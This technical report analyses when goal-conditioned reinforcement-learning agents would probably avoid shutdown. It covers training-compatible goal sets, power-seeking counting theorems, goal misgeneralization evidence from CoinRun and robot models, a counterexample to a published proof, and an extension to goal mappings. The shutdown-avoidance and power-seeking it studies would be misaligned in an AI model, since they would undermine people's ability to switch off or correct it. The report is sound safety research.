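# What goal-conditioned agents will pursue after training: training-compatible goal mappings and predictions of power-seeking

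## What does training leave undecided about a goal-conditioned agent?

A goal-conditioned agent is a decision-making program that receives its goal as an input, alongside its view of the world. For example, a robot might take the name of an object to fetch. One such program can serve many goals, including goals not used in training. But training tests only some goals in some situations, and many different ways of turning a request into behaviour can pass the same tests. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) argues that if training in effect picks an agent's goal at random from those that fit its training, the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. That argument concerns an agent with a single learned goal, whereas training a goal-conditioned agent leaves open the whole rule that leads from requests to objectives.

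### Basic terms

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns from numerical rewards. A small invented example is enough to introduce it. The example is similar to a gridworld used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022).

A robot stands in a room of five by five squares, with a red tile in the top-left corner and a blue tile in the top-right corner. A *state* fully describes the room at one moment by giving the positions of the robot and both tiles. The robot has four *actions* (up, down, left, right), and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a terminal state, and here it ends when the robot steps on either tile. The *reward* is a number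 that the trainer assigns to what happens. Because the room has finitely many states, a list with one number per state, called a *reward vector*, can fully describe a reward function.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by a power of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

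With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 four moves away is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the same reward eight moves away is worth about 0.43. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, while at values near 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. An optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

To make the robot goal-conditioned, its trainer adds a *goal input*, here the word "red" or "blue". The policy changes from π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, to π(a | s, g), where g is the goal input. In the standard setup, described in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), each goal has its own reward function, and the agent receives the goal together with the state at every step, with the goal fixed for the whole episode. The idea goes back at least to Leslie Kaelbling's work in 1993. According to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement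 Learning* (2020), Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced a single network for all goals in 2015, replacing a separate learned function for each goal with one that takes the goal as an argument. Their networks also worked well on goals that were new to them, which is much of the method's appeal.

### The request, the reward and the pursued objective

In ordinary speech, "goal" can mean several things, and these can differ from one another. In the room, the goal input is the word "red". The training reward is the trainer's rule that gives the robot 1 for reaching the red tile when the word is "red". The *pursued objective* is the reward vector that best describes what the robot acts to achieve, regardless of what it was asked to do. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, separates the request from the reward in its formal definition of a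 goal, which combines a vector that conditions the policy, a reward function, and a function that sets the timescale.

People specify the goal input and the reward, but training produces the objective the agent pursues, and an observer has to infer that objective from behaviour. It need not match the training reward. As Turner and Tadepalli (2022) note in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reward adjusts the network during training, but this does not ensure that the trained agent will aim at reward in situations outside its training.

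Some policies don't pursue an objective in any meaningful sense. Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's path is better explained by goal-seeking under some reward function or by a fixed program without one. In their gridworld, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking to a policy that kept walking to the target's former location, and 0.07 to a policy that got stuck when it started from a new square.

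### CoinRun: two objectives, one set of training data

The best-known case of an agent pursuing something other than what it was rewarded for comes from CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always against a wall at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

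"Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" call for the same moves in every training level, so a perfect training score could not show which goal the agent had learned. Krakovna and Kramar place both types of reward function in the training-compatible goal set, the set of reward vectors under which the agent's training behaviour was optimal. Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent stays competent in a new situation but earns little reward there, because it appears to optimise something other than the training reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same example to distinguish this failure, which occurs even though the training reward is correct, from goal misspecification, where the designer rewards the wrong thing.

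"The end of the level" is itself an ambiguous description of the agent's goal. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, which favours "move right" over "go to the wall". But the part of the same network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so one training run had produced two components with different proxies for the coin.

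Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. The training criterion can also matter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the failure can persist when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the agent's worst shortfall from the best achievable reward. In the paper's experiments, existing methods that aim to minimise this shortfall were more robust but did not always find the policies that the theorem describes.

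### Three mappings that fit the same training

A CoinRun agent receives no goal input, so the unknown is which single objective it pursues. For an agent that does receive goal inputs, the unknown is its *goal mapping*, a function that assigns to each goal input the objective the agent pursues.

Suppose that in the training of the room robot every "red" episode starts in the bottom-left corner and every "blue" episode in the bottom-right. The trained robot drives straight up four squares each time and earns the full reward. At least three mappings fit this record:

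- The robot does as asked. "Red" leads it to pursue the red tile and "blue" the blue tile, wherever they lie.
- The robot follows a feature that always accompanied the request. "Red" leads it to pursue the top-left corner, and "blue" the top-right corner.
- The robot ignores the request. Under either word it pursues the same objective, which assigns 1 to standing on any tile. From the bottom-left corner the red tile is worth 0.66 and the blue tile 0.43, so discounting alone sends it to the correct one.

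Now the operator moves the red tile to the middle of the left-hand wall, starts the robot in the bottom-right corner and types "red".

| Mapping | Training, "red" | Changed room, "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Does as asked | Red tile, 4 moves | Red tile, 6 moves |
| Follows the old place | Red tile, 4 moves | Empty top-left corner, 8 moves |
| Ignores the request | Red tile, 4 moves | Blue tile, 4 moves |

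Vision-language-action models controlling simulated robots show all three patterns. These models take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. They mostly learn by imitating human demonstrations, so fitting the training means reproducing the demonstrated movements, and no reward is involved. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied six such models on simulated tabletop tasks. When the researchers kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object in it, three models (OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA) still reached for the location used in the scene's original task. π₀ and π₀-FAST went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, as did π₀.₅ in most episodes. When the researchers instead moved the requested object, π₀.₅ reached it in 42 of 200 episodes, while the other five models went almost exclusively to its old location.

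A further test on π₀.₅ suggests that one network can contain more than one mapping. Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route from the instruction to the action but left open the route through the image. By a stricter count, reaches to the moved object rose from 29 to 64 out of 200. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made little difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. Success in those scenes therefore gave almost no information about which route controlled the arm.

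Information theory explains why a request can become idle. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from the inequality

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side measures how closely actions and instructions are related once the scene v is known, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction ℓ is given the scene. If each scene comes with only one instruction, the right side is zero, and the demonstrations provide no evidence against a policy that ignores the instruction. This holds in the invented room because the starting corner determines the word. To see how far it holds in practice, Lian and colleagues trained a model without any instructions. On three groups of tasks where each scene had one task, it succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of trials, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for a model that received instructions. On a fourth group, where several tasks shared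 a scene, it succeeded in 9.8% of trials, compared with 97.4% for the model that received instructions.

A model may represent a request internally without acting on it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify the category of prompt from a model's internal activity with over 99% accuracy, although the model's behaviour barely changed with the prompt. In one test, a robot model completed a task in 29 of 30 trials despite being told not to do it.

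The training data alone do not determine which mapping emerges. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, then tested them with the angles swapped. When the angles differed most, π₀ attempted the task that matched the angle instead of the instructed one in 99% of the swapped episodes, and π₀.₅ did so in all of them. SmolVLA, trained on the same demonstrations, never did, but it mostly failed, completing the instructed task in only 10% of those episodes.

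### Power-seeking and the shutdown test

A robot arm that reaches for the wrong bowl does little harm. The safety argument concerns a more general tendency, *power-seeking*, which in the technical sense means choosing actions that keep more future outcomes within reach. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

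Here V\* is the best return achievable from s under a reward function R, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent cannot control, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

For example, suppose the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a terminal state stays there, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or settle in one other state can pick the better of the two, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The result depends on which reward functions are included in the average. If all of them reward only the terminal state, the terminal state has the most power.

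Shutdown is the usual test case because it is simple to model as a single action leading to a state that the agent can never leave. A room robot that switches itself off at the start can reach neither tile, while one that stays on can still reach both. Shutdown also matters in practice because switching a system off is an obvious remedy when it misbehaves. Informal arguments also lead to the prediction that agents will avoid shutdown, by treating shutdown-avoidance as a special case of self-preservation, which is useful for many goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that these arguments need substantial further assumptions before they support conclusions about catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cautions that "power" in the formal results means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, whatever they are. An agent whose goal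 is to benefit people would also seek power in this sense, and the definition does not imply power over people.

### A request that training never included

Suppose the operator adds a green tile to the room and types "green". "Green" is a *held-out goal*, a goal input that never occurred in training. The robot may go to the green tile, but it may also treat the word as "red", head for some corner, or pursue an objective that has nothing to do with tiles. All of these behaviors are consistent with its perfect record on "red" and "blue".

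Behaviour that training does not constrain can still be orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents without a goal input to reach the single coloured shape in each maze, then tested them in mazes with two shapes. They gave each object a single score, fitted to part of the results. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Brown and Young also predict such preferences from the details of an agent's training history.

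Krakovna and Kramar assume much less, only that the learned objective fits the training, and still derive a prediction about shutdown. Their paper does not extend the argument to goal mappings. If we know only that an agent's mapping fits its training, what can we predict about how the agent will respond to a new request?

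## How does the original argument conclude that trained agents will probably avoid shutdown?

Krakovna and Kramar consider the simpler case of an agent without a goal input. For each training-compatible objective that makes shutting down the best choice in a new situation, they construct other training-compatible objectives that don't.

The construction works by swapping rewards between states, and it relies on an earlier theorem about what such swaps do.

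### Counting by permutation

Turner and colleagues wanted to know which actions are optimal under most reward functions in a given environment. Because there are infinitely many reward functions, they had to define "most". A reward vector's *orbit* is the set of all vectors formed by shuffling its entries among the states. One action beats another "for most reward functions" if, in every orbit, it is the better of the two at least as often as it is the worse.

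Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with a cut-down version of Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats fruit and flees ghosts. The game has three possible outcomes: the ghost kills the player, the player gets a cherry, or the player gets an apple. Suppose the agent values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order and picks the highest. The orbit has six members:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Agent's choice |
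|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is optimal in two cases and survival in four. Any three different numbers would give the same split, because the agent can reach two outcomes by surviving but only one by dying.

Turner and colleagues' shutdown result concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Only where such an agent ends up matters, such as a state in which it can stay forever. For any such state, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else, and the majority is strict if the agent has at least two other such states to choose from. An agent might still pass through an ordinary state of this kind on its way to a better one. But it cannot leave shutdown, so it can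 end up elsewhere only if it never enters shutdown.

Turner and colleagues also conjectured that the size of the majority grows with the number of options. If going right opens up 500 times as many options as going left, for example, then right should be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli proved this. They also showed that the result holds for any *retargetable* agent, even one that isn't optimal. An agent is retargetable if permuting the values in its objective can switch its choice. The Pac-Man agent is retargetable, since swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry makes an agent that would have chosen death choose the cherry instead. An agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest value is also retargetable, and it too survives in four cases out of six. An agent that runs into the ghost whatever its objective is not retargetable.

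The formal definition compares two sets of options, A₀ and A₁. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the agent picks something from A when its objective is the vector θ, and let Θ be the set of vectors under consideration. The agent is retargetable in n ways from A₀ to A₁ if each orbit has n permutations that meet three conditions whenever they act on a vector for which A₀ is the more probable choice:

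- Each permutation makes A₁ the more probable choice.
- The permuted vector still belongs to Θ.
- Two different permutations never produce the same vector, even if they start from different vectors.

The theorem then follows by counting. Suppose that N vectors in an orbit lead to A₀. Applying the n permutations to each of them gives nN vectors that lead to A₁, and these are all different. So A₁ wins at least n times as often as A₀, and its share of the decided cases is at least

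nN / (N + nN) = n / (n + 1).

In the Pac-Man example, N and n are both 2, and survival wins in exactly two thirds of the orbit.

Such a count does not by itself predict what any particular agent will do. As Thorstad objects, an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Turner has since become even more critical. In a May 2023 note at the top of the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which informally presents the early results, he describes the post's narrow technical claims as correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

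### Restricting the count to goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar accept that training does not pick goals from all possible reward functions. They keep the counting method but apply it to a smaller set.

S_train is the set of states that the agent visited during training, and S_ood ("out of distribution") is the set of all other states in the environment. The training record consists of pairs (s, a), where s is a state in S_train and a is the action that the trained agent takes there. A reward vector θ belongs to the training-compatible goal set, G_T, if action a has the highest expected return in state s for every pair in the record. For the room robot, S_train includes every state with the red tile in its usual corner and the robot on its usual route, while S_ood includes every state with the red tile in the middle of a wall.

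The vector θ also changes meaning. Turner and Tadepalli mostly treat it as a setting that designers control, such as the training reward function, and they treat retargetability as a property of the training process. For Krakovna and Kramar, θ is the objective the agent has come to pursue. Nobody sets this objective directly, so predicting it requires an assumption about how training selects it. Krakovna and Kramar use the random-draw assumption, which is that every member of G_T is equally likely.

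To use the counting theorem with Θ = G_T, they have to show that the permuted vectors are still compatible with training. They argue that the rewards of unvisited states do not affect the rewards the agent received in training, so permuting the rewards of unvisited states never takes a vector out of G_T. This step has an exception, explained at the end of this section, but the rest of the proof does not depend on its details.

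### Swapping shutdown with a recurrent state

The agent is now in a new state, s_new, which belongs to S_ood. One action always leads to a terminal state, s_term, which is also in S_ood. A₀ contains only this action, and A₁ contains all the others. In s_term, the agent collects that state's reward once, and then nothing more happens.

Other states can pay many times. A *recurrent state* is one to which some policy is certain to return. For example, if a robot can step back and forth between two squares, both squares are recurrent. Krakovna and Kramar measure how much these repeated visits are worth with the *expected discounted visit count*:

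V = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · 1(s_t = s_rec) ], summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

Here s_t is the state t steps after s_new, and 1(…) equals 1 when the agent is in the recurrent state s_rec and 0 otherwise. If the agent first arrives after d steps and then returns every k steps, the sum is γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γᵏ). A recurrent state can be used in the proof once this visit count exceeds 1. A neighbouring state in which the agent can stay has d = k = 1, so its visit count is 10 at γ = 0.9. A state three steps away, to which the agent can return every second step, has a visit count of γ²/(1 − γ²), which exceeds 1 only if γ is above about 0.71. As γ approaches 1, the visit count of every reachable recurrent state grows without limit.

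Let T be the reward of the shutdown state and R the reward of a usable recurrent state. Suppose that shutting down is optimal in s_new. Then it must be worth at least as much as going to the recurrent state and returning to it forever:

γT ≥ γRV.

Since V is greater than 1, T must be greater than R (leaving aside for now the case where both are zero). If we exchange the two rewards, shutdown gives a reward of R and the recurrent state gives a reward of T at each visit. Shutting down is then worth γR, while the recurrent state is worth at least γTV. Because T > R and V > 1, γTV is larger than γR, so shutting down is no longer optimal.

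For instance, suppose γ = 0.9, shutdown gives a reward of 5, and a neighbouring self-looping state gives 0.2 per visit. Leaving out the common factor γ, the agent compares 5 for shutting down with 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the loop, and shuts down. After the two rewards are swapped, it compares 0.2 for shutting down with 5 × 10 = 50 for the loop, and stays in the loop. Shutdown is optimal only if a single visit to it outweighs endless visits to anywhere else, so it needs an unusually high reward, and that reward would be worth even more in a state the agent can revisit.

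### From swaps to a probability

Each usable recurrent state provides one swap, so n usable recurrent states make the agent retargetable in n ways. Take three self-looping states, each one step from s_new, and set γ at 0.5, so that each has a visit count of 2. Let shutdown pay 8 and the loops 3, 2 and 1:

| Objective | Shutdown | Loop A | Loop B | Loop C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown (8 against 6) |
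| Swap with A | 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 | Loop A (16 against 3) |
| Swap with B | 2 | 3 | 8 | 1 | Loop B (16 against 2) |
| Swap with C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | Loop C (16 against 1) |

The swapped vectors are all different because each puts the highest of the four rewards, 8, on a different loop. There are 24 ways to arrange the four rewards. The agent shuts down in the six arrangements that put the 8 on shutdown and stays on in the other 18, which is three times as many.

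The same minimum ratio holds in every orbit within G_T. Because orbits do not overlap, it also holds for G_T as a whole. If every member of G_T is equally likely, the trained agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least n/(n + 1), where n is the number of usable recurrent states. This minimum is 50% with one usable state, 75% with three, and 99% with 99. Raising the discount factor makes more recurrent states usable, which raises the minimum probability.

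"Equal probability" needs a careful definition if there are infinitely many reward vectors. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests bounding and rounding the rewards, which leaves a finite number of vectors. The proof also works under the weaker assumption that each swapped vector is at least as likely as the original. Drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution satisfies this. If each swapped vector were only a tenth as likely as its original, ten usable recurrent states would guarantee only that the probability of avoiding shutdown is at least one half.

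Ties cause a small problem for the proof as published. The reward vector that assigns 0 to every state makes all actions equally good, so it is compatible with any training. Swapping its entries changes nothing, so its orbit has only one member. If the agent resolved ties by shutting down, it would therefore shut down under every member of this orbit. The same problem arises whenever shutdown, the recurrent state and all other reachable states give zero reward.

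The remedy is to count a vector on the shutdown side only if shutting down is strictly better than every alternative. The shutdown state's reward must then be positive, and the inequalities in the proof hold. Tied vectors belong to neither side. Turner and Tadepalli handle ties similarly. Their lemma gives n/(n + 1) as the minimum share of an orbit in which A₁ is *at least* as probable as A₀. The theorem therefore shows that shutdown is the single best choice for at most 1/(n + 1) of compatible goals. Exact ties have zero probability if rewards vary continuously and independently, but they are common when an objective assigns 0 to nearly every state.

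### The six assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions, which they would like others to relax or test:

1. The agent learns a goal during training.
2. Training selects this goal at random from the training-compatible goal set.
3. The environment has finitely many states and actions.
4. No state has a negative reward.
5. The discount factor is high.
6. The new situation is so different from training that the agent cannot get from s_new to any state it visited in training.

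The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, so that a reward vector can describe the agent, and that this goal is drawn at random, so that a count of vectors can be turned into a probability. Both assumptions are claims about what training does to real networks, and critics have mostly attacked the random draw.

The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. It can therefore ignore the rewards of other states the agent visits on its way to a recurrent state, because they cannot lower the total. If rewards could be negative, a long future could also give the agent a reason to shut down.

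The required discount factor γ depends on the environment. If the agent is one step away from a self-looping state, any γ above 0 is enough for n = 1. If every recurrent state is far away and slow to revisit, γ must be close to 1.

The assumption about distance from training ensures that the agent can reach only recurrent states that were not visited in training, so the proof can swap their rewards. In Krakovna and Kramar's CoinRun example, an agent in a level with a displaced coin cannot get to a level with the coin at the end. The assumption is stronger than necessary, because the proof would still work if the agent could return to familiar states, as long as the swaps involved only unvisited recurrent states.

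### A floor and not an estimate

The guaranteed share, n/(n + 1), is only a minimum, and the true share can be much higher, as a simple case worked out for this report shows. An agent in s_new can either shut down or move in one step to any of n states where it can stay forever. The rewards of the shutdown state and these n states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and training does not restrict them.

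Let shutdown pay x. Staying in a loop that pays r is worth r/(1 − γ), so the agent shuts down only if every loop pays less than (1 − γ)x. For a given x, a single loop does so with probability (1 − γ)x, and all n of them with probability ((1 − γ)x)ⁿ. Averaging over x gives

P(shutdown) = ∫₀¹ ((1 − γ)x)ⁿ dx = (1 − γ)ⁿ / (n + 1).

The chance of avoiding shutdown is 1 minus this:

| Loops | Guaranteed minimum | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
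|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| 3 | 75% | 81.8% | 96.9% | 99.98% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 96.8% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The gap arises because many orbits contain no shutdown cases. If the highest reward in the earlier example with three loops and γ = 0.5 were 5 instead of 8, the best loop would be worth 2 × 3 = 6 even when shutdown had the reward of 5, so the agent would stay on under all 24 arrangements. The theorem's bound includes only the partners constructed for each shutdown case, so it leaves out these orbits, which add to the total for staying on.

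Other reward distributions meet the minimum exactly. If one of the n + 1 states has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, the orbit has n + 1 members. The agent shuts down in one of them and stays on in the other n, whatever the discount factor. So to estimate how often agents avoid shutdown, we need to know what their rewards look like, which the theorem does not specify.

The result also depends on how the model represents a switched-off agent. Krakovna and Kramar let the agent collect the shutdown reward once. Turner and colleagues define a terminal state as one that leads only to itself, so a switched-off agent keeps collecting the same reward forever. Under that convention, shutdown in the uniform example is one more loop. The agent chooses it with probability 1/(n + 1) at every discount factor above 0, so with one other loop it avoids shutdown half the time instead of 75% or 95%. Wherever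 the table shows a probability of avoiding shutdown above the guaranteed minimum, the excess comes from counting the shutdown reward only once.

The number n also depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. Turner and Tadepalli analyse Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player can stay in the first room or leave it. They consider an agent that picks the final screen with the highest reward. Their n is roughly the number of screens that require leaving the room divided by the number that do not, and it is very large because each combination of score, inventory and location is a separate screen.

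Thorstad uses this feature to object to the counting argument of Turner and colleagues. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely inside Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the counting theorem implies that most reward functions make entering optimal. In the uniform example, with nine self-looping dream states and one ordinary loop, entering Dreamland would be optimal 90% of the time. Thorstad finds it plausible that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally, but he points out that this reply abandons the style of counting that led to the prediction about shutdown.

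### When a swap makes a goal incompatible

The proof relies on the claim that permuting the rewards of unvisited states keeps a goal compatible with training. A small counterexample, worked out here from the paper's definitions, shows that this is not always true.

An agent lives in a room and has two actions there. It can stay, or it can leave through a one-way door into a corridor. From the corridor, it can shut down or go into a storeroom, where it remains forever. The trained agent always stays in the room, so it has never visited the corridor, the storeroom or the shutdown state. The discount factor is 0.9. Consider an objective that assigns 1 to the room, 0 to the corridor, 5 to shutdown and 0 to the storeroom. Counting rewards from the next step onwards, the agent's options in the room are worth

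- staying: 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9
- leaving to shut down: 0.9² × 5 = 4.05

Staying is optimal, so the objective fits the training. If the rewards of shutdown and the storeroom are swapped, leaving for the storeroom gives a reward of 5 at every step from the second onwards, for a discounted total of 0.9² × 5/(1 − 0.9) = 40.5. The total for staying is still 9, so an agent with this objective would have left, and the objective does not fit the training.

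The swap left the rewards received in training unchanged, as Krakovna and Kramar's reasoning requires, but whether an action is optimal also depends on the rewards the agent passed up. The example satisfies their assumption about distance from training, because no path leads from the corridor back to the room. That assumption covers only paths from the new situation to the old one, and the problem here comes from a path in the other direction.

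In this environment the theorem's conclusion fails too. The numbers 5, 1, 0 and 0 have 12 different arrangements over the four states, of which five are compatible with an agent that stays in the room:

| Room | Corridor | Shutdown | Storeroom | Best choice in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Storeroom |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
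| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Tie |

With one usable recurrent state, the theorem implies that at least as many objectives favour the storeroom as favour shutdown. In fact, one objective favours the storeroom and two favour shutdown.

The agent could have left the room during training and did not, so under its objective nothing beyond the door can be worth more than staying. This limits the storeroom's reward much more than the reward of shutdown, because the agent could collect the storeroom's reward forever. Suppose the rewards of the room and corridor are still 1 and 0, and the other two are drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. If training placed no restriction on those two, an agent in the corridor would avoid shutdown 95% of the time. Compatibility with training requires the storeroom's reward to be at most about 1.11, which lowers the figure to 55%.

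The proof can be repaired by adding the condition that no sequence of actions leads from a training state to any state whose rewards the proof swaps. Those rewards then don't affect the value of any action in training, so swapping them cannot make the training behaviour suboptimal. CoinRun meets this condition, since the coin's position is fixed within a level and no action turns one level into another. The condition also holds if the agent tried every action in every state it visited in training, often enough to see every possible result, because any state reachable from a training state would then itself be a training state. The repaired theorem therefore applies when someone places the agent in a new environment, but not when the agent could have got there from a training state through its own actions.

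## What changes when the unknown is a whole mapping from goal inputs to objectives?

An operator can put a goal-conditioned agent into a new situation without moving it, by typing a request that training never included. No published paper appears to extend Krakovna and Kramar's theorem to this case, so the definitions and proofs below are new, although they combine published parts.

### Mappings that fit the training

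Let m(g) be the reward vector that a goal mapping m assigns to the goal input g. For each trained goal g, let S_g be the set of states that the agent visited in training while g was its goal, and let a_g(s) be the action that the trained agent takes in state s under g. The *training-compatible mapping set*, M_T, contains every mapping that makes all of this behaviour optimal:

M_T = { m : a_g(s) is optimal in s under m(g), for every trained goal g and every state s in S_g }

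For an agent with a single goal input, this is just the training-compatible goal set G_T.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, use a very similar set. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines the "feasible set" as all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal, and notes that this set is usually infinite, however many demonstrations there are. M_T requires the objective for each trained goal to lie in a set of this kind.

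In the original argument, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one objective. The definition of M_T requires a stronger assumption, that the agent has an objective for every possible input, including words it has never encountered. If a robot freezes when someone types "green", no reward vector usefully describes what it is trying to achieve, and the argument does not apply to that word.

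### One separate choice for each goal

The condition for a trained goal g involves only m(g), and held-out goals have no condition at all. So if nothing else restricts the mapping, we can build a compatible one by choosing an objective for each goal separately. In mathematical terms, M_T is a product:

M_T = G_T(g₁) × … × G_T(g_k) × Θ × … × Θ

Here g₁ to g_k are the trained goals, G_T(g) is the set of reward vectors that fit the agent's training under g, and Θ is the set of all reward vectors. Θ appears once for each held-out goal.

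For example, suppose a robot stands on a square with a red, a blue and a green tile beside it, and an episode ends when it steps on a tile. In training it received only the words "red" and "blue", and it always stepped on the tile of that colour. To keep the count small, let an objective assign either 0 or 1 to each tile, which allows 2³ = 8 objectives. Stepping on the red tile is optimal under the four objectives that assign 1 to the red tile and the one that assigns 0 to every tile, so "red" has five compatible objectives. "Blue" also has five, for the same reason. "Green" never occurred in training, so it has all eight, and M_T has 5 × 5 × 8 = 200 members.

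Each of the eight objectives for "green" occurs in exactly 25 of these mappings. The green, red and blue tiles are each the single best destination under one of the eight. If training in effect picks a mapping at random from M_T, an agent told "green" is no more likely to pursue the green tile than the red or blue one, even though the agent has a perfect record on "red" and "blue".

The closest published parallel is a general result about learning in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026). The paper considers a series of prediction problems, each with its own unknown function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs. Even after a learner has seen the complete functions for the earlier problems, every possible function for the next problem fits equally many ways of continuing the series. An objective in the tile example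 is such a function, from three tiles to two values. The robot's training reveals less than this learner has seen, since it only narrows "red" and "blue" to five objectives each, but the result for "green" is the same.

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that useful predictions require an *inductive bias*, a preference for some patterns over others that does not come from the data. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the related point that, without further assumptions, it is easy to design sets of tasks in which an agent cannot generalise to new tasks.

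One such assumption is that a formula connects the goals. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) infer from an expert's decisions how a reward function depends on a context, such as a patient's age and weight. In their main analysis the reward is a linear function of the context, so each demonstration also carries information about contexts the expert never faced. Such a formula rules out most of the combinations in the product.

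The product structure does not depend on perfectly optimal behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues also consider experts whose return falls short of the best achievable by a limited amount. If M_T limits this shortfall separately for each trained goal, it is still a product. If it instead limits the total shortfall over all trained goals, a larger shortfall under "red" leaves room for only a smaller one under "blue", so the objectives for the two words can no longer be chosen independently. "Green" is unrestricted in both cases because the agent has no training behaviour under "green".

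### A familiar room can be new

A simple change of bookkeeping turns the mapping problem back into a problem with one objective. Instead of the state s alone, we can treat the pair (s, g) as the agent's situation. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) gives the rule for how such pairs change. In slightly different notation, it is

P((s′, g′) | (s, g), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if g′ = g, and 0 otherwise.

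Actions change the state as usual, while the goal stays the same for the whole episode. A goal mapping is then a single reward vector with an entry for every state-goal pair, and M_T is the ordinary training-compatible goal set of the larger environment made up of these pairs.

The theorem's states are now pairs of a situation and a goal input, which changes what counts as new. A robot may have started every training episode on the same square, but that square paired with the word "green" is still new if the robot never received that word in training.

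Unvisited state-goal pairs can outnumber visited ones. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (Purves, Liò and Cangea, 2022) describes a test environment in which the agent flips one bit at a time in a row of bits, and each goal is a target row. With ten bits there are 1,024 rows and 1,024 possible targets, which make 1,048,576 pairs. An agent trained on 100 targets might see every row many times, but it would have seen at most 102,400 pairs, fewer than 10% of the total.

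Two of the repaired theorem's requirements are that no route leads from the new situation to a training state, and that none leads from a training state to a state whose reward the proof swaps. Both hold automatically for held-out goals, because no action changes the goal and so no route connects pairs with different goals. They hold even in the bit-flipping environment, where the agent can turn any row into any other.

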